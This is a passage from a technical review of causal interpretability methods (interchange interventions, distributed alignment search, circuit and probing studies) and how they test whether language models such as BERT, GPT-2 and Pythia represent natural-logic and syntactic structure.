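The experimenters compared the method with ordinary training and two other ways of using the algorithm. In multi-task training, BERT was also trained so that a linear classifier could read the relation at the chosen location. In data augmentation, they replaced the verb phrases in one example with those from another and used the algorithm to label the new sentences.

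Interchange intervention training brought both ordinary accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy to about 100% when the variable was at layer 6 or later. Earlier layers gave lower accuracy, and adding the multi-task objective improved the results from layer 6 on. Data augmentation also produced perfect labels, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low.

Two networks can label MQNLI almost perfectly while only one keeps the relation where the experimenters want it. The test swapped whole vectors, and only at the chosen locations, so the augmented network might still store the relation above another word or spread it over several.

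The near-perfect labels are less impressive than they look. Geiger and colleagues attribute the success of data augmentation to the new sentences, which remove the difficulty of the hardest split. The swaps do much the same, because swapping the relation in the composition tree has the same effect on the label as replacing the verb phrases. Each swap therefore gives the network the answer for a combination that the split may have withheld.

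The experiment shows that BERT can be trained to store this relation in one place and use it as natural logic requires. It is not evidence that BERT does so without being trained to, and it covers only one of the tree's 14 variables. Showing that training can produce a structure is enough when the goal is to impose that structure on a network, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) does with the same method for patients with type 1 diabetes.

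### Learning which part of a vector to swap

Distributed alignment search addresses the original question about existing networks. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses in the earlier tests. They try locations one by one, which is slow and may miss the best location, and they assume that each variable has its own set of neurons. A network may instead store several variables in overlapping patterns across the same neurons.

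Another small network for "p and q" shows the problem. It has hidden units H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. In the base input only q is true, and in the source input both are true. Copying H₁ from the source into the base changes H₁ to 0.60 and leaves H₂ at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false", whereas it would answer "true" if H₁ held p.

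The two units hold p and q in a rotated form. If H₁ and H₂ are plotted as a point on a plane and the plane is turned by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. Swapping the first new coordinate and turning the plane back gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, so the earlier failure came from the choice of axes.

For a vector with hundreds of numbers, the method learns the rotation:

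1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the vectors h and h′ at the chosen location.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Multiply the result by R⁻¹, put it back into the base run, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the answer with the algorithm's, and adjust R to reduce the error.

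The new vector is R⁻¹(P₀Rh + P₁Rh′), where P₁ keeps the k swapped coordinates and P₀ keeps the rest. The network's weights do not change. The k coordinates define a subspace, a set of directions within the original space. An algorithm with two variables gets two separate subspaces, and each can take its values from a different source.

The experimenter still chooses the layer, the token and k, the size of the subspace. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k too. The candidate algorithm also has to come from outside the method, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where".

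### MoNLI again

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a BERT fine-tuned on MoNLI until it labelled every training and test example correctly. They looked only at the vector for the marker at the start of the input, because rotating all the tokens' vectors together would have needed about 15 billion parameters. That vector has 768 dimensions, and they tried subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions at layers 7, 9 and 11.

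They compared three algorithms. The first, INFER, has one variable for the relation between the swapped words and another for negation. The second has only the relation variable. The third has only a variable for the identity of one of the swapped words and leaves all other computation to the last step. All three label MoNLI correctly, so only interchange interventions can distinguish them. The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy at each layer.

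| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Closest match to single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation and negation | 67% | 100% | 92% | 51% |
| Word relation | 91% | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Identity of one word | 89% | 96% | 93% | 50% |

The last column comes from replacing each learned rotation with the nearest alignment that assigns whole neurons to variables. Its figures are about what guessing between two labels would give. There is no comparison with the 2020 method of swapping whole vectors, which could not have separated the relation from negation here because it would have moved both at once. Geiger and colleagues also report a direct search over groups of neurons, but its nine figures are identical to those in their table for an unrelated task, so one set is probably a copying error.

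At layer 9, INFER fits perfectly with 256 dimensions for each variable, whereas in 2020 the largest subset on which BERT matched INFER covered 3.7% of MoNLI. The better alignment must explain some of that improvement, since the nearest groups of neurons fail in the same network. But the networks also differ, as the 2020 BERT still got a tenth of its negated test pairs wrong, and nobody ran the new method on it.

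### The relation, or the two words?

Swapping a subspace to move the relation between two words from one example to another would also succeed if the subspace held the words themselves. Suppose the base example has "trees" and "elms" and the source example has "pugs" and "dogs". Copying "forward entailment" into the base changes the answer, but so does copying both "pugs" and "dogs", because the two words determine their relation.

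Geiger and colleagues therefore kept the first rotation fixed and learned a second one within the subspace, looking for a smaller part that carried the identity of one word. For example, the experimenter could keep "trees" from the base and replace "elms" with "plants" from a source. The algorithm then predicts the label for "trees" and "plants". If the subspace held only "forward" or "reverse", no part of it could carry "plants".

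These swaps succeeded 97% to 98% of the time. Geiger and colleagues concluded that what looked like a representation of the relation was a "data structure" holding the identities of two words. In a network that judges whether pairs of objects match, accuracy on the same test was about 50%, so the subspace in that network seems to represent whether the objects match rather than the objects' identities.

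This conclusion counts against natural logic as an account of layer 9. INFER's first step reduces two words to one of two relations, and a vector that still holds both words has not completed that step. If the vector depended on particular words, that would also help explain why the largest subset in 2020 used so few of MoNLI's hyponyms. Geiger and colleagues report the word test only for layer 9, so the relation might still appear later in the network.

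The word test may also be flawed, because swapping only the relation could give the right answer even if the subspace held no words. Suppose "plants" came from a source whose premise had "flowers". The source's relation is forward entailment, which is also the relation between "trees" and "plants". This could happen often, since broad words tend to be the broader member of whatever pair they appear in. A source whose premise had "organisms" instead would separate the two explanations, because its relation is reverse entailment. Geiger and colleagues do not report how many of their swaps used sources like this, so the evidence for word identities is good but not conclusive.

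### How much freedom a rotation has

The 2020 search chose among 36 locations, whereas choosing a 256-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space involves 256 × 512 = 131,072 free parameters. Geiger and colleagues learned the subspace for each one-variable algorithm from 10,000 swaps. With so many free parameters, the subspace might fit those swaps without revealing anything general about the network. The scores above are the best of three runs and appear to come from the swaps used in training, though the paper also plots accuracy on unseen swaps.

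One useful control is to try the method on a network that cannot do the task. Geiger and colleagues did this with random, untrained networks on the matching task. In small networks, no rotation raised interchange intervention accuracy above chance, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because the search had more random structure to exploit. They report no such control for BERT on MoNLI.

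### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that any algorithm for a task fits any network if an arbitrary reversible mapping replaces the rotation. The theorem has five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
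- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in suitable layers, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the second condition, if one ignores rounding in computer arithmetic.

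The proof constructs a mapping that carries out the algorithm itself. On MoNLI, for instance, each hidden state belongs to exactly one pair of sentences. A mapping could therefore identify the sentences, work out the word relation, and write it into one coordinate, while the spare coordinates preserve everything else. After a swap, the reverse mapping would look up a hidden state from which BERT gives the answer that INFER predicts, so every swap would succeed even if BERT never computed the relation.

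Such a mapping might exist but be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They used reversible neural networks as the mappings and made them more complex by adding layers. On the matching task, complex mappings reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in untrained networks. In trained networks, rotations worked much worse at the third layer than at the first, but the complex mappings worked almost perfectly at all three. An experimenter would therefore conclude that the variables are easiest to find early in the network when using rotations, but not when using complex mappings.

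They also studied indirect object identification, in which a language model must complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has a single variable that records the order in which the names appear. An eight-layer mapping fitted this algorithm to untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the mapping fitted nearly perfectly throughout training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

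That last result is a reason to prefer rotations, and the theorem does not apply to them. Sutter and colleagues are still cautious, because rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task. A restricted mapping may miss real structure, while a flexible one may find structure that the network lacks, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between them. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

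Testing on new data partly addresses this problem. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the complex mapping failed on the test set. It had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for their order. An equivalent check on MoNLI would learn the rotation on some words and test it on others. Geiger and colleagues split the words this way when they fine-tuned the network in 2020, but they do not describe such a split for the rotation.

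### Dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping even a one-dimensional subspace can mislead. They say the swap can make a network behave as if a variable had changed by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

A swap along a direction v works only if the source and base differ along v and movement along v can change the output. A direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated directions. One is causally disconnected, meaning its value differs between inputs but does not affect anything later in the network. The other is dormant, meaning it could change the output but has the same value on both inputs.

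Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output. The base input is 1, the source input is 5, and the swap is along the direction that weights the first two units equally.

| Hidden unit | Value on base | Value on source | Output weight | Value after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (disconnected) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Second (dormant) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
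| Third | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Network's output | 1 | 5 | | 5 |

The first two units sum to 1 on the base and 5 on the source. The swap raises the base's sum to 5 by adding 2 to each unit, so the second unit goes from 0 to 2. Its output weight doubles this to 4, and adding the third unit's 1 gives 5, exactly the output the network would give if the input had changed. But in every ordinary run the second unit is zero and the output comes entirely from the third unit.

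Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2. They used distributed alignment search on indirect object identification and found a direction in an MLP layer (a part of a transformer that processes each token separately) that seemed to encode the position of the names. But earlier work on the same model had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP layers because many directions in these layers' hidden activations don't affect the next step.

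They do not reject the method. They found another direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They consider subspaces of the residual stream less prone to the illusion. The MoNLI experiment used vectors of this general kind, which is mildly reassuring, but the experimenters had no independent account of how BERT solves the task to check their result against.

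Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, first object to how Makelov and colleagues detect an illusion. The test removes the part of v that has no effect on later layers, then repeats the swap with what is left. If the effect mostly disappears, v counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third unit in the example, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Changes to the second and third units that cancel each other out don't affect later computation, and the third unit's direction partly consists of such a change. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, and the output after the swap is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly classifies the third unit as illusory.

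Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Swaps in the MLP layers produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, though the model gets 91.6% of the ordinary examples right. They would call that a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how far the swap moved the model's relative preference between the two names, which can change a lot even when the answer stays the same.

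These are good objections to the test and to the choice of measure, but they don't refute the original example, in which the swap produces 5 through a unit that is zero in every ordinary run. Wu and colleagues reply that this is a fact about the network, which one can describe as copying its input by two routes, with a third that cancels one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that such a description is possible, but find it implausible that so many MLP layers contain pairs of routes that cancel perfectly. They disagree partly about what an explanation is for. Someone can control the network using either direction, but needs the third unit to understand how it normally produces its answers. Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also became a co-author of the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

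### Sorting the failures

A score below 100% doesn't show which inputs an algorithm fails on. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) return to the 2020 graph of examples joined by successful swaps. They look for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined, a slightly looser standard than a clique, in which every pair is joined. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which the 2020 experiment didn't do.

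Li and colleagues first discard any input that the network answers incorrectly, so that the network's mistakes don't count against the algorithm. If the network is right but the swaps don't match the algorithm, they keep the input, usually in a leftover group, and compare it with the inputs that fit. The difference may show what the algorithm is missing.

In one experiment they trained GPT-2 to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between symbols. They began with a deliberately crude algorithm whose only variable was the final answer, and found a location where 78% of swaps succeeded. In the group of inputs that fitted this algorithm, "A and B" was always false, so the answer depended only on C. In the other group, "A and B" was always true. This suggested adding "A and B" as a variable, and in a second round they separated A from B. They concluded that the network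 uses this formula and not the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

Another experiment gave a language model ten statements about people filling containers with drinks and asked who had filled a particular container. The candidate variable, the position of the relevant statement, worked for the first three positions and the last, but not for those in between. A classifier using the model's internal features picked out new inputs on which 98% of swaps succeeded.

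The third experiment shows why high accuracy within a group needs careful interpretation. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama 3.1, another language model, that represented the language spoken in a city. Only 14.3% of swaps succeeded on held-out data, but the method found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with about 98% accuracy. Within an English-speaking group, every swap replaces English with English, so even a subspace with no effect would pass. Li and colleagues recognise that the subspace fails between languages and does not represent language in general. But their definition of a good group does not require any swap to change the answer, whereas the 2021 experiments included that requirement.

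Li and colleagues note that their method must start from a candidate algorithm, and that they tested mostly algorithms with one variable. None of their experiments involves natural logic. The obvious place to try the method is the 2021 MQNLI result, where nobody identified what the examples in BERT's largest clique had in common. Researchers could use it to look for a missing variable among the examples outside the clique, but not among those that BERT labelled wrongly, because both this method and the 2021 analysis exclude them.

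## Studies that test one linguistic distinction instead of a whole algorithm

The natural logic experiments began with a procedure for deriving a label from the words of two sentences. Researchers can also test a single contrast from linguistics or logic, such as the one between a sentence with "not" and the same sentence without it. This requires only pairs of inputs that differ in that respect and a measure of how the network responds. Researchers don't have to align a full algorithm with the network, and they usually don't have to fine-tune the network on a special dataset, so they can study much larger language models than BERT.

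### Context and word relation as separate causes

*Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023) started from the same two factors as INFER, the algorithm tested on MoNLI, but examined only the networks' answers. In its examples, the premise and hypothesis share a context and differ in one word or phrase, as in "I do not have any sugar" and "I do not have any brown sugar". The monotonicity of the context and the relation between the inserted words (narrower, broader or unrelated) determine the correct label.

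A causal diagram shows these dependencies as arrows. The context affects the correct label only through its monotonicity, and the word pair affects it only through the relation between the two words. A trained network may also take shortcuts, so the diagram has extra arrows to the network's answer. Some start from the exact wording, for example if a network associates a particular word with "entailment". Others start from monotonicity or the relation alone, for example if a network never answers "entailment" in a downward monotone context.

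Changing the monotonicity of an English context requires changing its words, so Rozanova and colleagues replaced either the context or the word pair. They compared replacements that change the correct label with those that don't.

| Part replaced | Before (premise / hypothesis) | After | Should the answer change? | Number of replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pair | There's a cat on the pc / machine | There's a cat on the tree / fruit tree | yes | 22,640 |
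| Word pair | There are no students / first-year students yet | There are no people / women yet | no | 25,960 |
| Context | You can't live without fruit / strawberries | All fruit / strawberries study English | yes | 14,270 |
| Context | He has no interest in seafood / oysters | I don't want to argue about this in front of seafood / oysters | no | 20,910 |

They estimated each effect as the share of replacements that changed the network's answer. Ideally this share is 100% when the label changes and 0% when it doesn't. As the examples show, recombining contexts and words produces some nonsensical sentences, so a network may sometimes fail because a sentence is strange.

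The revised version, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, gives results for the same eight networks. Three of them had extra training on HELP, a fairly small dataset designed to improve monotonicity reasoning. These are the figures for replacing the word pair:

| Network | Answer changed when it should not | Answer changed when it should |
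|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SNLI | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| BERT, with HELP | 33.2% | 36.1% |
| RoBERTa, trained on MNLI | 34.3% | 61.3% |
| RoBERTa, with HELP | 27.6% | 75.4% |
| BART, trained on MNLI | 34.2% | 61.8% |
| BART, with HELP | 26.8% | 76.6% |
| RoBERTa, trained on four NLI datasets | 29.4% | 68.2% |
| InfoBERT, trained on three NLI datasets | 29.1% | 67.4% |

BERT changed its answer about equally often whether or not the label changed, while the larger networks responded much more to relevant changes.

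The larger networks did worse on the context replacements. Those trained only on the standard datasets seldom changed their answer when a new context required it. RoBERTa trained on MNLI changed its answer less often when the new context required a change than when it should have made no difference. Adding HELP to the training data improved the results, while adding more standard data did not. However, HELP also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI, scored with two labels, from 94.1% to 66.8%.

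Rozanova and colleagues conclude that even the networks that score best on standard tests rely too heavily on word relations. In the 2023 version, they guess more specifically that networks like RoBERTa answer "entailment" whenever the premise has the narrower word, whatever the context.

The word relation alone cannot explain RoBERTa's answers, though. RoBERTa changed its answer 34.3% of the time when the relation stayed the same, which a network that followed only the relation would never do, so the particular words evidently affect its answers too. A low score for unwanted changes can also be misleading. RoBERTa has one of the best scores for ignoring irrelevant changes of context, but a network that ignored context altogether would have a perfect score.

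### Removing a feature, or keeping nothing else

These replacements change the input, so they don't show what the networks store. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, used amnesic probing to look inside similar networks. In this method, the experimenter trains a linear probe to read a feature from a vector, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats this until no linear probe can read the feature. The experimenter then puts the altered vector back into the network. If accuracy falls more than it does after removing random directions, the network presumably relied on the feature.

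They applied the method to the final vector that the NLI classifier receives. For RoBERTa trained on MNLI and HELP, removing the word relation changed accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, and removing monotonicity changed it by 0.09. Removing both also had almost no effect, although the correct label depends only on these two features.

Removing the label itself lowered this network's performance by only 1.6 points, even though the classifier needs that information to answer. This makes it hard to explain the earlier result by saying that the network has already worked out the label by the last layer and no longer needs the features used to derive it. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the vector holds the same information in many directions and that the method removes too few of them. If so, a null result from amnesic probing does not show that a network ignores a feature.

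They therefore tried the opposite, deleting every direction except the probe's, and called this mnestic probing. Accuracy recovered quickly when they kept the directions for the word relation, and even faster when they kept those for the label. It rose little faster with the directions for monotonicity than with random ones. This agrees with the finding that networks respond more to word relations than to contexts. The evidence is weak, though, because as few as three random directions were sometimes enough to restore full accuracy.

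### A syllogism circuit in GPT-2

Generative language models can be tested by having them complete an argument instead of predicting an NLI label. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it gave "C" a higher probability than "B" as the next word. This form is close to a monotonicity inference because the second premise makes B at least as specific as C, and the conclusion replaces the B of the first premise with C in the upward monotone argument of "all".

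Kim and colleagues looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's components that produces a particular behaviour. They compared an intact argument, "All A are B. All B are C", with a broken one, "All A are B. All D are C", which no longer links A to C. They ran the model on the broken argument while setting one component at a time to its state in the intact argument, which is an interchange intervention with the broken argument as the base. Components that brought back the preference for C presumably respond to the link between the premises. In a separate test, they changed all the letters to find the attention heads that carry the letters.

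The mechanism they found has four stages:

1. Some heads favour B, because "A are" was followed by "B" earlier in the text.
2. At the second B, other heads detect that the letter has already occurred.
3. At the position of C, one head in layer 11 reads this information and writes a signal that lowers the score of B.
4. Further heads carry the result to the end of the text, where C now has the higher score.

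The model reaches C largely by ruling out the letter that appears twice. Kim and colleagues call this error correction and distinguish it from applying an abstract rule of inference. To confirm the circuit's role, they replaced the outputs of its heads with average values, and performance fell. When they kept the circuit's heads and averaged all the others instead, the model performed as well as it had originally.

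The circuit also matters when words replace the letters, but then it accounts for most of the model's performance only on arguments with true premises, such as "All men are humans", and not on those with false ones, such as "All people are blond". The subject of the argument should not affect the choice between the other two terms. Changing the subject made no difference on average when the terms were letters, but with words it reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by about three times its original size. Other heads that encode knowledge about the world apparently interfere.

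Kim and colleagues then tested all 15 syllogism forms that are valid without further assumptions. They report that the circuit is necessary and sufficient for every form on which the model is at least 60% accurate. Grouping their results by whether a premise is negative gives a cleaner division:

| Forms | Accuracy | Circuit necessary | Circuit sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with only "all" and "some" | 43% to 84% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
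| Ten with a negative premise | 4% to 59% | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The circuit is sufficient for all the affirmative forms, including one on which the model does worse than chance, but for none of the negative ones, such as "All A are B. No B are C. Therefore, no A are C". Natural logic handles "all" and "no" with one procedure, and the two words differ only in their signatures, but GPT-2 Medium seems to have no such common procedure. Since all 15 forms are valid, the comparison also doesn't test whether the circuit would reject an invalid argument with the same repetition, such as "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are C".

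Kim and colleagues found similar patterns of suppression in several other models, including Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, which got every letter syllogism right. Qwen 2.5 also suppresses the repeated term, but at the end of the text. Similar components evidently don't guarantee correct answers, since the billion-parameter Pythia, one of the models with a "compatible" pattern, scored only 30% on letter syllogisms.

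### Does a model build "not gas" or suppress "gas"?

Natural logic leaves open what a model does with the word that "not" negates. To study this, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, compared prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with the same prompts without "not". A model could start with words for animals and suppress the amphibians, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" and use that to promote suitable answers.

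They first tested six open-weight models, released between 2023 and 2025, on 648 pairs of prompts. The models preferred the right answer to the wrong one on 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation but only 45% to 58% of those with it. For example, a model might complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding "not" moved the model's preference in the right direction, though not always far enough. These models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what those systems can do.

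Zhou and colleagues trace many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that often occur with the negated word. When they stopped those layers from moving information between words, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are slightly inflated because they chose the best layers for each model using the same prompts.

Zhou and colleagues studied the mechanism in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. By about layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier can detect from the vector at the negated word whether "not" came before it. Attention around layer 14 then carries information to the end of the prompt, and disabling it there sharply reduces accuracy. They translated the output of this attention directly into scores for words. For "not gas", the promoted words included "solid". In more than 80% of examples, at least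 one of the ten most promoted words at some layer was related to "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase. Words related to Y were among the most suppressed in just over 30%. They conclude that the models both suppress Y and build a representation of "not Y", but mainly do the latter.

However, the comparison is biased towards that conclusion. Far more words relate to "not in Asia" than to "in Asia", so a list of ten is more likely to include one by chance. The promoted words also differ from negation in MacCartney and Manning's sense. "Gas" and "solid" are an example of alternation, because they exclude each other but a liquid is neither. The model may be retrieving a typical alternative to gas instead of representing everything that is not gas. Translating vectors into single words cannot settle this, since few single words name a complement. The disabling experiments are stronger evidence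 that this attention matters, whatever it represents.

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, located sensitivity to negation in a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. The result is harder to interpret because disabling those heads weakened the sensitivity on the study's own sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside test set.

### Twenty-nine contrasts in syntax

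Syntax offers many more contrasts of this kind, because linguists routinely work with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) turned an existing collection of such pairs into 29 tasks for testing interpretability methods. For example, the next word should be "is" after "The author near the senators" and "are" after "The authors near the senators". They used versions of the language model Pythia with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned.

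Each test swaps the part of a vector that lies along a single direction (a one-dimensional subspace). Arora and colleagues measure the effect with a log odds-ratio. If "is" is ten times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is ten times as likely as "is" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 100, and the score is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. A swap with no effect scores 0.

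They compared seven ways of choosing the direction. Distributed alignment search, which learns the direction from the effects of the swaps themselves, won easily. But it might also succeed where there is nothing to find, so they added a control that replaced the expected words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she". No model has a reason to connect a masculine subject with "dog". These are four of the results for the largest model:

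| Method | Average effect | Effect beyond the control |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Most of the learned direction's advantage disappears, while the probe's score rises because some of its swaps moved the control words the wrong way. The learned direction even had some effect in a model with random weights, so a large effect alone is not evidence of a linguistic mechanism.

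One task relevant to monotonicity uses the word "any", which is natural after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" but not after "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed". Linguists have long connected this use of "any" with downward monotone contexts, such as the one "no" creates. In the billion-parameter Pythia, the information that distinguishes "no" from "the" passes through the vectors at "that", then the auxiliary "has", and then the main verb. Early in training, it goes directly from the subject to the end of the sentence, and the intermediate steps appear later. This shows in detail where the information travels, but a model that only stored the word "no" could pass the same test. To show that the model tracks monotonicity, one would need to swap between "no" and other downward monotone expressions, such as "few" or "without".

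### Carrying a gap from questions to clefts

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used the same kind of swap between expressions to study another phenomenon. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is understood as the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Many theories hold that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share this structure despite looking different.

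Boguraev and colleagues studied seven constructions, each with a matched version that has no gap. Four of them appear here with the two controls:

| Construction | Sentence and next word | Matched sentence and next word |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked → full stop | I know that the man liked → him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → full stop | It was clear that the man liked → the boy |
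| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked → full stop | Actually, the man liked → the boy |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → was | The boy and the man liked → him |
| Control: agreement | The boy that the man liked → is | The boys that the man liked → are |
| Control: verb type | Last night some man ran → full stop | Yesterday that boy liked → him |

They used distributed alignment search to learn a direction from one construction, such as embedded questions, in versions of Pythia with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They then used the same direction, without further training, to insert a gap into sentences of another construction, such as clefts. If the two constructions had separate mechanisms, the direction should have little effect on the second. In another version, they learned the direction from all constructions but one and tested it on the remaining one.

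This design addresses much of the concern that *CausalGym* raised. A flexible search may find a direction that works on its training sentences for no good reason, but that direction is unlikely to also work on a different construction. In single-clause sentences, transfer to the other filler-gap constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position tested. Results were similar across the three model sizes.

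The verb-type control tests whether the direction simply makes a full stop more likely. Its two sentences differ in a relevant way only at the verb, because the earlier words are chosen at random. A swap at those earlier words should therefore have no effect, whatever the direction represents. The fair comparison is at the verb, where the control still showed less transfer.

Transfer was also uneven. It was generally stronger when the fillers matched in animacy ("who" with "who", not with "what"), which standard accounts of these constructions do not treat as important. Directions from some constructions transferred widely, while other constructions mostly received transfer. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models learn robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for rare ones. But directions from relative clauses, the most common construction, transfer little, and topicalisation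 is rare but receives little transfer. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to linguistic dissimilarity. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and had only seven constructions to compare.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the test on a model trained on far less data, and their results complicate the explanation. The model was the size of the small GPT-2, and its training data was about 100 million words of text chosen to resemble what a child might encounter.

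| Direction learned from | Tested on | Largest log odds-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalisation | Topicalisation | 9.79 |
| Topicalisation | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Topicalisation | 6.21 |

Again, there is some transfer between the constructions, but less than within each one. The rare construction transferred better to the common one than the reverse, although Desai and Nair had predicted the opposite based on frequency. This difference faded with further training. They also caution that punctuation may affect the results, because some of the vectors come from full stops and question marks.

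### From one clause to two

Desai and Nair write out the causal model behind these tests. It has one variable, whether a filler is present, which affects the next word. Such a small model is easy to test at scale. Boguraev and colleagues needed only 200 sentences and their matched versions to learn each direction.

A one-variable model makes no predictions about how steps combine, which becomes a problem with longer sentences. In "I know who the woman said that the man liked", the filler "who" belongs to "liked", a verb in a second clause. Boguraev and colleagues tested directions learned from one-clause sentences at each position in sentences like this. The directions worked up to "woman", lost most of their effect from "said" to the second "the", and recovered by "liked".

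They attribute the early success to the model reading from left to right, so that it has no information yet about the second clause. The drop in the middle could occur because the model stores the waiting filler in a different form while it processes "said that", keeps a separate record for each clause, or uses a mechanism that has little in common with the one-clause case. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would have to write a candidate algorithm that specifies what the model stores at the clause boundary and how it uses this at the second verb. The algorithm would need at least two variables, which the researcher would swap both separately and together.

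The measure of success is also looser than interchange intervention accuracy, because a log odds-ratio above zero counts as an effect even if the model's preferred word stays the same. Boguraev and colleagues ask how consistent a model's behaviour must be before it counts as following a rule. They note that human grammar may be just as uneven, so imperfect transfer could mean that the model has learned the rule badly or that the linguists' rule is too neat.

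## What linguistic theory supplied to these experiments

The studies of single contrasts borrowed categories from linguistics, such as "filler" and "gap", while the natural logic experiments borrowed a whole procedure. That procedure gave the experimenters named intermediate variables, a predicted output for every swap, rival structures to compare, and data whose difficulty they could control. Some of this required a semantic theory, but a programmer with no linguistics training could have supplied much of it.

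### Variables with a short list of values

Geiger, Lu and colleagues had to decide what the intermediate steps of MQNLI might be before they could search BERT for them. They took 14 candidates from the composition tree, each with a few possible values. For instance, the relation between two object noun phrases takes only four values, however many nouns and adjectives the vocabulary contains.

A programmer could easily have invented the variable in INFER without linguistic theory, since anyone who reads a few MoNLI examples will notice that one word is broader than the other and that "not" reverses the answer. Inventing the variables for MQNLI would have been harder. A programmer would probably have translated the sentences into logic and run a theorem prover, as Geiger and colleagues did to label the data, but a prover's intermediate steps are lines of a proof, not relations between phrases.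 Grouping together all pairs of phrases that are interchangeable in every context would probably produce relations like inclusion and exclusion, but this would repeat work that MacCartney and Manning published in 2009.

The short list of values also made the theory falsifiable. INFER allows only two values for the word relation, so Geiger and colleagues could later test whether layer 9 of BERT held more information than that. They found evidence that it still held the words themselves, which counts against natural logic but would be compatible with a vaguer hypothesis, such as "this layer handles word meaning".

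### A prediction for every swap

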